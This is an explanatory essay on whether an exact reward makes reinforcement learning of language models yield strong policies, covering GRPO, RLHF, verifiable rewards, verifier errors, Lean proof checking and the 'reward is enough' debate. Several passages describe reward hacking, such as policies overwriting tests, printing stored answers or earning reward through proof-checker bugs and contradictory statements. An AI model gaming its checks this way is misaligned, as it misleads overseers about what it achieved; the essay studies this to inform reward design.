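# Whether a perfect reward makes reinforcement learning perfect, and what self-evaluation adds to training

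## How reinforcement learning trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the high-scoring attempts more likely. Some people argue that if a designer could score every output exactly, this training would produce at least a very strong model, if not a perfect one, so the remaining work is to build good checkers.

### Policy, reward and objective

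A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Developers first train the network to predict the next token in very large bodies of text (pretraining), then usually train it further on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, points out that models trained only in these two stages can still give unhelpful, misleading or unsafe answers. Reinforcement learning normally comes next. It needs a way to score the model's own attempts, but no example answers to copy.

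In the vocabulary of the field the model is a policy, a rule π that gives each possible output y a probability π(y | x) when the prompt is x. The reward r(x, y) is a number attached to that output. Training searches for the policy with the highest average reward, less a penalty for moving away from the starting model π₀:

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

E stands for the average over prompts and over outputs drawn from the policy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is zero when π and π₀ agree and grows as π puts weight on outputs that were unlikely under π₀. The coefficient β controls how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from π₀. Liu and colleagues justify the penalty mainly on the grounds that the reward is flawed, and that without the penalty the policy can drift far from the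 starting model and exploit errors in the reward.

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each output by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the starting model is right 10% of the time, then a β of 0.5 multiplies the probability of each right answer by about 7.4 before rescaling, and the share of right answers rises to 45%. With a β of 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and nearly every answer is right. A language model has too many possible outputs to compute this solution directly, so training approaches it by sampling.

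### One step of training, with numbers

*What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the training loop. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, the current policy writes several complete attempts at each, a reward function scores them, and the trainer uses the scores to slightly adjust the network's weights. The updated policy then writes the next batch of attempts. Writing the attempts is by far the slowest part because the policy generates them one token at a time.

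The report *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, gives an idea of the scale. DeepSeek trained an early version, called R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. Each attempt could run to 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later.

A raw score is not enough to update on. A score of 0.7 might be excellent on a hard question and poor on an easy one, so the trainer needs something to compare it with. The advantage of an attempt is how much better it did than that comparison point, and its sign decides whether the update makes the attempt more or less likely. The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its comparison point from a second network that learns to predict the reward, typically a network about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a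 cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and compares each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. For a group of G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of attempt i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a mathematics problem and two are correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones 0.25 below. The average squared distance from the mean is (2 × 0.5625 + 6 × 0.0625) / 8 = 0.1875, which gives a standard deviation of √0.1875, or about 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58, so the eight advantages sum to zero. This calculation divides the squared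 distances by the number of attempts, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) does. Dividing by seven instead would give a standard deviation of 0.463 and slightly smaller advantages.

The same arithmetic for other results shows how the method weights rare outcomes:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
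| 2 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A lone success on a hard problem gets a strong push upward, and a lone failure on an easy problem gets an equally strong push downward. If all eight attempts score the same, every advantage is zero and the group gives the update no direction.

In the basic version of GRPO, the trainer next gives every token the advantage of its whole attempt, so a muddled line in a correct solution gets the same +1.73 as the step that solved the problem. The algorithm then divides each token's probability under the current policy by its probability when the policy wrote it, and multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The two probabilities differ because the policy is usually updated several times on one batch of attempts. DeepSeek, for example, generated 8,192 attempts at a time and split them over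 16 updates.

To raise the result, training makes tokens from good attempts more probable and tokens from bad attempts less probable, up to a limit. This limit, called clipping, removes the incentive to move a token's probability outside a band around its old value. Suppose the band is 20%, which Verma gives as typical, and a token's old probability was 0.10. If the attempt was correct, raising the probability past 0.12 adds nothing to the result. If it was wrong, lowering the probability below 0.08 adds nothing. The width of the band varies a great deal in practice. *DeepSeek-R1* used a far wider band in one stage, on the grounds that a narrow band cuts off the learning signal from many tokens, though a wide one risks instability.

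GRPO also subtracts the KL penalty from the objective. The coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1*, which also replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. With such a small penalty and a reference model that changes during training, the policy can move far from its starting point.

### Where the reward comes from

None of this machinery depends on how anyone arrived at the score. For language models there are two main sources.

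In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a model fitted to human preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known example, InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from the language model GPT-3. About 40 contractors ranked sets of four to nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The researchers then fitted a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, so that the preferred response in each pair would tend to get the higher number. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a person prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of two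 points 88%. Finally, the team used PPO to train the policy to raise this predicted score, with a KL penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger.

The reward in such a system is an estimate of people's preferences, which are themselves noisy. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some contractors' choices predicted the others' choices about 70% of the time. The comparisons also omit the reasons for each choice. In one pair that Liu and colleagues reproduce, a person asked who the president of South Africa was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, but a reward model could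 learn from this to favor the correct name, the cautious tone or the greater length.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the fitted model with an automatic check. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly released models, introduced the name. One of its training sets is GSM8K, about 7,500 school-level word problems with known answers. A program extracts the final number from the model's output and compares it with the answer key. A match earns 10 points and anything else earns 0. The working does not affect the score. A second group of prompts contains instructions with a checkable constraint on the response, and a small function for each type of constraint checks whether the response meets it. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* describes running the code against prepared test cases.

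The source of the reward and the algorithm that uses it are separate choices. GRPO is now closely associated with checked answers, but only by habit. *DeepSeekMath* ran GRPO on the scores of a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* ran PPO on an automatic check.

Many developers use both sources. For mathematics, code and logic, DeepSeek used rules and avoided learned reward models because it had found them prone to reward hacking, in which the policy raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. For general requests, where no rule was available, it used reward models for helpfulness and safety. It limited the preference-based rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage, because longer training on them risked reward hacking. According to Liu and colleagues, the difficulty in RLHF is estimating a hidden preference from noisy comparisons, while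 in RLVR it is finding rare successes in a huge space of outputs.

### How checked rewards became standard

Practice changed over about two years. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) presented o1, a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long written chain of thought before answering. *Tulu 3* followed in November with its open recipe. In January 2025, *DeepSeek-R1* described how training with rewards for checked answers alone, without prior supervised fine-tuning, had raised R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. Raschka (2025) observed in *The State Of LLMs 2025* that essentially every major developer released a reasoning version of its model after that.

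By December 2025 the researcher Andrej Karpathy was calling RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). He explained that RLVR yielded so much capability per dollar that laboratories used computing power for it that they had meant for pretraining. As a result, by his account, models stayed about the same size while reinforcement learning runs became much longer. In 2026 RLVR appears as a routine last step of training. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose training ends with RLVR and a variant of GRPO, chosen over RLHF because a program could unambiguously check the response to every training prompt. Verma ran the experiments in *What Broke & Why* on one or a few graphics processors.

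### Measuring success, and the two ways a check can fail

With a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the average reward of a policy is simply the chance that a single attempt is correct. This quantity is called pass@1. The chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is pass@k. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimate it by drawing n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and working out what fraction of all possible sets of k would contain at least one success:

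pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In the group of eight attempts with two correct, pass@1 is 0.25. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight, and 15 of them contain only wrong attempts, so pass@4 is 55/70, or about 0.79. Eight attempts make for a rough estimate, and Chen and colleagues drew 200 per problem.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ greatly. Codex, the programming model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of 164 problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. On one of the harder problems, a single attempt had a 0.005 probability of success, but a hundred independent attempts would include a success about 39% of the time. A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is correct. For a version of Codex with further training, picking the attempt that passed the tests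 solved 77.5% of the problems, while picking the one whose tokens the model had rated most probable on average solved 44.5%.

All these figures assume that the check is correct. But a verifier, the program or model that decides whether an output earns the reward, can reject a right output (a false negative) or accept a wrong one (a false positive). According to Chen and colleagues, a common cause of false negatives is comparing a program with a reference solution, which rejects programs that do exactly the same job but are written differently. Tests can produce false positives, because a faulty program can pass them all and still fail on an input that nobody thought to include. Chen and colleagues' own problems had an average of 7.7 tests each.

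Either error directly changes the advantages. If the verifier marks one of the two correct attempts in the group of eight as wrong, the other correct attempt gets +2.65. The mismarked one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong attempts, so the update makes a correct solution less likely. If the verifier instead accepts one wrong attempt, all three accepted attempts get +1.29, and the update reinforces the wrong attempt as strongly as the two correct ones.

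## What it means to compute a reward perfectly

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, uses r* for the reward the designer intends and r̃ for the reward the verifier gives. With a perfect reward, the two would be equal. In practice, people use "perfect reward" for four different properties, and a verifier can have some of them without the others.

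A check is sound if it returns the verdict its own rule gives, with no bugs or tampering. It is faithful if the rule captures what the designer wants. It is robust if the verdict is right for every output the policy could produce, including strange ones nobody thought of when writing the rule. It is practical if it is fast enough, and uses little enough compute, to run on every attempt at every training step. A robust check is sound and faithful on every output. Robustness is a separate term because people usually test checks on ordinary outputs, while training pushes the policy toward whatever scores well.

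### Games, answer keys, tests and profits

A win at Go comes close to having all four properties. Under the scoring rules that Go programs normally use, a short program can determine the winner by counting stones and surrounded points at the end of the game. Only legal moves are allowed, so the rule covers every final position. If the designer wants a policy that wins, the rule measures exactly that. But each result covers one game against one opponent. A policy that trains only against copies of itself gets an exact result for every game, but those results don't directly measure how it would do against a different style of play.

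Comparing a letter with the answer key of a multiple-choice test is just as simple and takes almost no compute, although the key may contain mistakes. Whether the check is faithful depends on its purpose. With four options, random guessing is right a quarter of the time on average, and a lucky guess earns the same reward as an answer based on knowledge. Gupta and Joshi point out that a designer who wants sound reasoning has to count a right answer with faulty working as a false positive.

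With a test suite, the rule is that the program must pass the tests, and a computer can usually check this in seconds. The designer wants a program that works on all inputs, but a program that recognizes the test inputs and prints stored answers would also pass. In some training environments the policy can overwrite the tests, and then the check is no longer sound, because it can accept a program that fails the original tests.

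A company's yearly profit is less objective than it looks, because it depends on accounting choices, such as how many years the company takes to write off the cost of a machine. Owners usually want the company to be worth more in the long run, but a manager can raise this year's profit by neglecting maintenance, and can raise the reported figure further through fraud. DeepSeek's R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question during training. Doing the same with yearly profit as the reward would take 16 companies with the same starting position, and a year's wait before the first update.

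### What a proof checker certifies

In an earlier survey that Gupta and Joshi discuss, Srivastava and Aggarwal argue that RLVR effectively eliminates reward hacking because a policy cannot trick a compiler or a proof checker. Formal proof is the best case for that view. In Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, a person or a model writes a theorem's statement and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that the proof establishes the statement. *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the Lean Language Reference, warns that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the intended one.

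For example, a post on the Xena mathematics blog, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), states Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement. But Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false and cannot be proved. As a training prompt it would be useless, because every attempt would score zero. The opposite mistake is a statement whose assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the policy can earn the full reward without solving the intended problem.

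Both mistakes occur in the collections of problems that researchers use to test provers. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers over 13 released versions of five Lean collections, about 10,000 problems, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings, such as for a division whose divisor isn't guaranteed to be nonzero. Lean defines 2/0 as 0, so such a statement still has a meaning, though perhaps the wrong one. For 398 findings, the checkers could prove the defect. Of these, 199 are axioms in a single collection, ProverBench. An axiom is a claim that the file assumes without proof, so a prover could simply cite it. The versions overlap, so these totals are not an error rate.

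In one example, the midpoint of every pair of 997 points in the plane is colored red, and the task is to prove that there are at least 1,991 red points. An early formal version did not require the points to be different. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point, so the statement is false. Another problem concerns an endlessly repeating word with shortest period N. The formal version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period, but zero is smaller than N, and every word repeats after zero letters. Because the assumption could never hold, the theorem was true regardless of its conclusion.

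Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with proven defects and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. Errors can also make problems too easy. In another collection, some statements had lost part of their content, and restoring it lowered the provers' pass rates. The system Aristotle exposed one such error when it found a trivial proof of a problem by the mathematician Paul Erdős, which had been stated in a weaker form than he intended. Nobody had noticed the mistake before.

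A machine can detect some of these faults. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a test that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and runs the proof again. If the proof still passes, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the theorem's assumptions contradict each other. One formula prompted the test. Its formal version had looked faithful when translated back into ordinary mathematics, but its assumptions turned out to be contradictory.

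No such test can establish that a statement means what people think it means, and checking this for advanced mathematics can take a lot of reading. According to Xena, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture relied on more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematical library. The problem is harder if the reward has to judge a written argument. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) argues that a model translating a written proof into Lean can change the proof's meaning to produce a version that Lean accepts. Lean's acceptance is then weak evidence that the original proof is correct. This objection does not apply to a reward for finding any valid proof of a fixed, correctly stated theorem.

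Soundness can fail too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about a simple number sequence, and Lean's kernel accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to a missing check in the kernel. A week-old version of an independent checker also accepted the proof, because of an unrelated bug. Lean's developers pushed a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

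Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being told to. But a policy can earn reward through a bug without trying to exploit it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues describe at least three proofs by DeepSeek-Prover-V2 that triggered a bug in an older version of Lean, which reported success although the kernel had never checked the theorem. Rewarding such proofs during training would make them more common.

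Breitner responded to the kernel bugs with con-leche, a checker that comes with a proof of consistency. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), this rules out programming mistakes in the checker, but not in the compiler that builds it. Con-leche is also fast, checking all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge released in November 2026 needed checks of both its statement and its proof. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the two separately. Experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement. Several checkers, including con-leche, then accepted the proof. One critic objected that the proof uses a geometric condition that its author had defined as always true. In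 *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?*, Schiller (2026) answers that an empty intermediate step does no harm if the checker is sound, because only the final statement has to mean what was intended. Schiller's own build of the 175,187 files took 52 hours on a 20-core machine. That would take too long to repeat for each of millions of training attempts, although the proofs in ordinary training runs are far smaller.

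### How close a proxy has to be

A designer who cannot get a perfect reward might settle for a proxy, a simpler reward that at least never pushes in the wrong direction. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when this is possible. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that policy π earns under one reward function, and J₂(π) the average under another. The pair is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

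J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In words, switching from π to π′ raises one reward and lowers the other. If this is not true of any two policies in the set, the pair of reward functions is unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward never lowers the intended reward. Two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all the policies in the same order, and a reward function is trivial if it gives every policy the same reward.

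If a prompt has only two possible outputs, A and B, with intended rewards of 1 and 0, a policy is a single number p, the probability of A. Its average intended reward is also p. A proxy that gives A 0.6 and B 0.5 has an average score of 0.5 + 0.1p. Both scores are wrong, but the average rises whenever p rises, so the proxy is equivalent to the intended reward. With two outputs, only the order of the scores matters. If they are swapped, the average becomes 0.6 − 0.1p, and moving p from 0.8 to 0.2 raises the proxy from 0.52 to 0.58 while cutting the intended reward from 0.8 to 0.2.

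Suppose there is also a third output, C, which is wrong but accepted by the verifier. The intended rewards for A, B and C are then 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0 and 1. A policy that produces A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time averages 0.9 on both rewards, while a policy that always produces C gets 1 on the proxy and 0 on the intended reward. One false positive is therefore enough to make the pair of rewards hackable, however unlikely C was at the start.

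Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: over the set of all stochastic policies, two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The core of the argument is that a policy that picks at random between two others earns the corresponding mixture of their rewards. If a non-trivial pair is unhackable, some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Mixing the best and the worst in different proportions gives a scale from bottom to top. Any other policy matches one point on this scale under the first reward and one point under the second. If the two points differed, a mixture halfway between them would beat the policy on one reward and lose to it on the other, which is exactly what unhackability forbids. So the points coincide for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. (Policies that choose afresh at each step, without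 a single random choice at the start, need a longer proof.)

Randomness makes the condition much stricter. Skalse and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms, the pair is unhackable. If it can act at random, the proxy gives 0.6 to a policy that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, and 0 to one that always cleans only the kitchen. The owner values these policies at 0.6 and 1, and so prefers the one the proxy ranks lower. The stricter result applies to language models because they sample their outputs. Considering only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy does not remove the problem.

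Skalse and colleagues call this standard arguably too strict. A proxy is hackable if a harmful switch exists, even if training may never make it. The definition also treats wrongly rejecting a good output the same as wrongly accepting a bad one, although training is unlikely to stumble on excellent behavior that scores badly.

### An exact reward that costs too much

If a reward has no errors but is too slow to compute, the designer may have to train on a flawed substitute. Suppose a panel of experts always reaches the right verdict but needs an hour for each output. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million attempts, which would take one panel about 2,650 working years to judge. The designer would instead fit a reward model to a few thousand of the panel's verdicts and train on the model's scores, as in RLHF.

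The reward model learns from a small sample, and the policy can produce outputs unlike anything in it. Suppose 10% of the starting model's outputs are good and get a score of 1, and nearly all the rest are bad and get 0. One output in 10,000 is bad in an unusual way, and the reward model mistakenly gives it a 2. On a random sample, the reward model agrees with the panel 99.99% of the time. But the best policy weights outputs by exp(r/β), which strongly favors the outputs that mistakenly got a 2. They make up about 0.3% of this policy's outputs when β is 0.5, and about 96% when β is 0.1.

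A designer can keep sending new outputs to the panel and refitting the reward model during training. This works for mistakes that show up in time and do limited damage. It works less well for a policy that can plan, because the policy might find a high-scoring course of action without ever having tried it. If that action does irreversible harm, the panel will judge it too late to prevent the harm. The designer can also penalize outputs that look unfamiliar or use a larger β. Both reduce the risk, but they also discourage good outputs that are new.

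### Exactness

An exact reward is therefore one for which

r̃(x, y) = r*(x, y)

for every training prompt x and every output y that the policy could produce, where r̃ is the number that training actually uses. A bug in the check, a rule that misses the intention, or a single unusual output with the wrong score each breaks the equality. So does a learned substitute, even if the right verdict was available at a higher price. Adding the same constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the ranking of policies unchanged and does no harm. Exactness is always relative to a particular r*: a comparison with a correct answer key can be exact for final answers and inexact for sound reasoning.

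## The argument that an exact reward yields a strong learner

The argument has four premises:

1. The reward is exact.
2. During training, the policy produces at least some successful attempts.
3. The updates turn those successes into a better policy, within a feasible amount of time and computing power.
4. What the policy learns carries over to its use outside training.

The conclusion is that training yields a strong policy and, if it continues without limit, a perfect one. A perfect policy requires stronger versions of the premises. The attempts have to include the best possible outputs, the updates have to continue until no better policy is left, and the policy has to perform as well in use as it did in training. The network also has to be large enough to represent the best policy. One can therefore accept that training yields a strong policy without accepting that it yields a perfect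 one.

Objections to the argument apply to different premises. Faulty answer keys, incomplete tests, misled reward models and the lack of a dependable check for many tasks all count against premise 1. Developers who let a model grade answers are trying to supply the missing reward. Premise 2 is false for a task so hard that every attempt fails. Premise 3 is in doubt if learning is too slow, or if the updates only make the model more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. Premise 4 fails if a policy learns the wrong aim from correct rewards, or if skill at checkable tasks doesn't extend to other work.

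### A guarantee for small problems

For small problems there is a proof. It concerns Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. A state is a description of the situation that includes everything relevant to what happens next. The entry estimates the total reward from taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. After every action the learner observes the reward r and the new state s′, and moves the entry part of the way toward a new estimate:

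Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, b) ]

The maximum is over all actions b in the new state, and the step size α sets how far the entry moves.

Suppose that in state A the learner can stop, which gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or continue, which gives no reward and leads to state B. The only action in B gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. With γ = 0.9, continuing is worth 9 and stopping 1. All entries start at 0, and α is 0.5. If the learner happens to stop first, the entry for stopping rises to 0.5 while the entry for continuing stays at 0. A learner that always takes the action with the highest entry will then stop every time and never receive the reward of 10, although every reward it does receive is exact.

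If the learner is made to try both actions, it collects the 10 in state B the first time it continues, and B's entry rises to 5. The second time, the entry for continuing rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25, which is more than stopping can ever be worth. With further visits, the reward in B raises the entry for this earlier decision toward 9.

Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the table converges to the true values with probability 1 under these conditions:

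- There are finitely many states and actions, and each pair has its own entry in the table.
- The probabilities of the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action, and they stay the same over time.
- The rewards are bounded and γ is below 1.
- The learner tries every action in every state infinitely often.
- For each entry, the step sizes add up to infinity but their squares add up to a finite number. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on satisfy this. They are large enough in total to correct any starting error, and they shrink fast enough for random noise to average out.

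Once the table is correct, choosing the action with the highest entry in each state is an optimal policy.

The theorem requires the learner to try everything without end. This guarantees premise 2, because the learner will eventually find every possible success. Premise 4 raises no difficulty either, because the learner will have practiced in every state where it has to act. Premise 3 holds only in part, since the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes. As for premise 1, the result is optimal for whatever reward the learner received, whether or not the designer intended that reward.

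A language model is far from meeting these conditions. Its state is the prompt plus the text so far, and its action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁵ possible three-token sequences, almost 200 million times the number of attempts in R1-Zero's whole training run. A network also doesn't store its estimates in separate entries, so changing its weights to correct one estimate changes others too. In 1995, Leemon Baird published a small example in which such estimates grow without limit. PPO and GRPO are also different algorithms from Q-learning. The theorem proves the argument for one idealized case, so the evidence for language models has to come from experiments.

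### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known broad statement of the idea. It hypothesizes that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximize an agent's reward in its environment. A squirrel that minimizes hunger, for example, needs perception to identify good nuts, memory to find the ones it has buried, and some social skill to keep others from stealing them. In a rich enough environment, maximizing even a simple reward requires all these abilities. The paper also conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error in such environments will acquire these abilities in practice, and that this could lead to artificial general intelligence.

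The hypothesis doesn't depend on premise 3, because it concerns what a good reward maximizer must be able to do. Silver and colleagues define a good agent as one that succeeds at maximizing reward, "perhaps using as-yet-undiscovered algorithms". The conjecture does depend on premise 3, but they don't guarantee how much experience an agent would need, and they acknowledge that people can construct environments in which learning fails.

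Their argument also depends much less on exactness than the numbered argument does. In their view, intelligence may emerge from almost any reward if the environment is complex enough. They imagine an agent that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects. To maximize its reward, it might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, invent new technology or build a corporation. The agent would be extremely capable, but nobody would want what it was doing. On this account, a crude reward can be enough to produce a capable agent, but whether that agent serves its designer's purpose depends on how exact the reward is.

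In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), Herbert Roitblat objected that the thesis is "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and that its proponents repeat it without offering specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because if every ability that helps an agent succeed counts as serving reward, it is hard to say what observation would refute the hypothesis. The conjecture is easier to test, because we can check whether an agent acquires the abilities.

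In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself*, Alexander asks whether any environment's reward could teach an agent to design reinforcement learning agents. People can do this intellectual task, so a general intelligence should be able to do it too. Rewarding an agent for each new agent it designs would encourage it to produce simple ones quickly. The reward has to measure how good the new agents are, which is difficult. Even training an agent that learns chess leaves open whether reward can produce an agent that designs chess learners, then one that designs designers of chess learners, and so on. Going through abilities one at a time will therefore never prove the general claim. Alexander concludes only that the step from reward to general intelligence is not trivial.

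Another reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* by Peter Vamplew and colleagues (2022), argues that a single-number reward cannot adequately represent several competing goals, and that an agent trained on one could behave unsafely. A delivery robot that earns 1 point per parcel and loses 100 for injuring someone gains if an injury lets it deliver 101 more parcels. No fixed penalty can rule out every such trade if the number of parcels has no limit. One number can represent weighted combinations of goals, including trade-offs that change over time, as Silver and colleagues had written, but someone still has to choose the weights. The difficulty for premise 1 is that the intended reward may not exist as a single number.

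### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei made the practical version of the argument in a July 2025 post, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*. Some tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits most people would take years. Writing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance can make checking easier.

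Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. Five conditions make a task easy to verify:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Speed: checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scale: many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
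4. Low noise: the verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Wei's reason is that under these conditions a network can make many updates, each containing a lot of information. This is an argument for premise 3. Speed and scale make a check practical, and low noise brings it closer to exact without making it exact.

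The fifth condition matters for premise 2. Wei concedes that most benchmarks score each solution only as right or wrong, and suggests averaging over many examples to get a continuous score. That average can rank two models but not two failed attempts at the same problem, and a policy that has not yet solved the problem needs the second kind of ranking.

Wei's evidence is that nearly all popular benchmarks of the previous ten years met the first four conditions, and that AI has since solved most of the benchmarks researchers proposed. Wei partly acknowledges that this evidence has a selection effect, because benchmarks that are hard to check are less likely to become popular. The record therefore shows a lot of progress on checkable tasks but contains few uncheckable ones for comparison. The law is also hard to refute because it covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", and a defender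 can always call an unsolved task impossible.

Wei gives the example of Google's AlphaEvolve, which searches for solutions by proposing computer programs, scoring them and building on the best ones. One of its problems was to fit 11 hexagons with sides of length 1 into the smallest possible outer hexagon, and it reduced the best known side length from 3.943 to 3.931. This problem meets all five conditions. Wei points out that performance on new cases doesn't matter here, since the only aim is to solve this one problem. The argument therefore doesn't need premise 4 in this case. But AlphaEvolve runs language models whose weights stay fixed during the search, so its success is evidence for searching with a good check and provides little evidence about whether updates produce a better policy.

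### From board games to Olympiad problems

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (2018) describes how DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the three games from their rules alone. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. A network takes a board position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the result. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search of 800 simulated continuations, then favors the moves that look best after the search. After the game, training adjusts the network to predict the actual result and to match the search's choices. The search usually picks better moves than the network would alone, so it gives the network a useful training target at every move, even though the reward comes only once per game.

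For chess, AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself in nine hours, using 5,000 of Google's specialized processors to generate them. After four hours it overtook Stockfish, the strong conventional program DeepMind used for comparison. In a later match of 1,000 games it won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. Training for Go took 13 days and 140 million games.

Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so AlphaZero trained on almost none of them. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this case, but AlphaZero still reached superhuman play. This is strong evidence that a network can generalize from a tiny sample of positions.

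Games also suit the argument unusually well. When two equally weak copies of a Go program play each other, one still wins, so the program has successes to learn from at the start of training, and its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. The program can simulate the consequences of any move exactly. After training, it plays the same game it trained on, although superhuman Go programs have lost to odd styles of play that their training did not prepare them for.

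R1-Zero applied the same principle to language, starting from a model that already had some skill. That model was right 15.6% of the time on the mathematics competition. If every training question had been that hard for it, a group of 16 attempts would have contained at least one correct answer about 93% of the time (1 − 0.844¹⁶). Pretraining had in effect satisfied premise 2. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the trained model's accuracy was 77.9%, rising to 86.7% when the most common answer among several attempts was used. During training, the attempts grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though nobody had shown the model examples of long reasoning.

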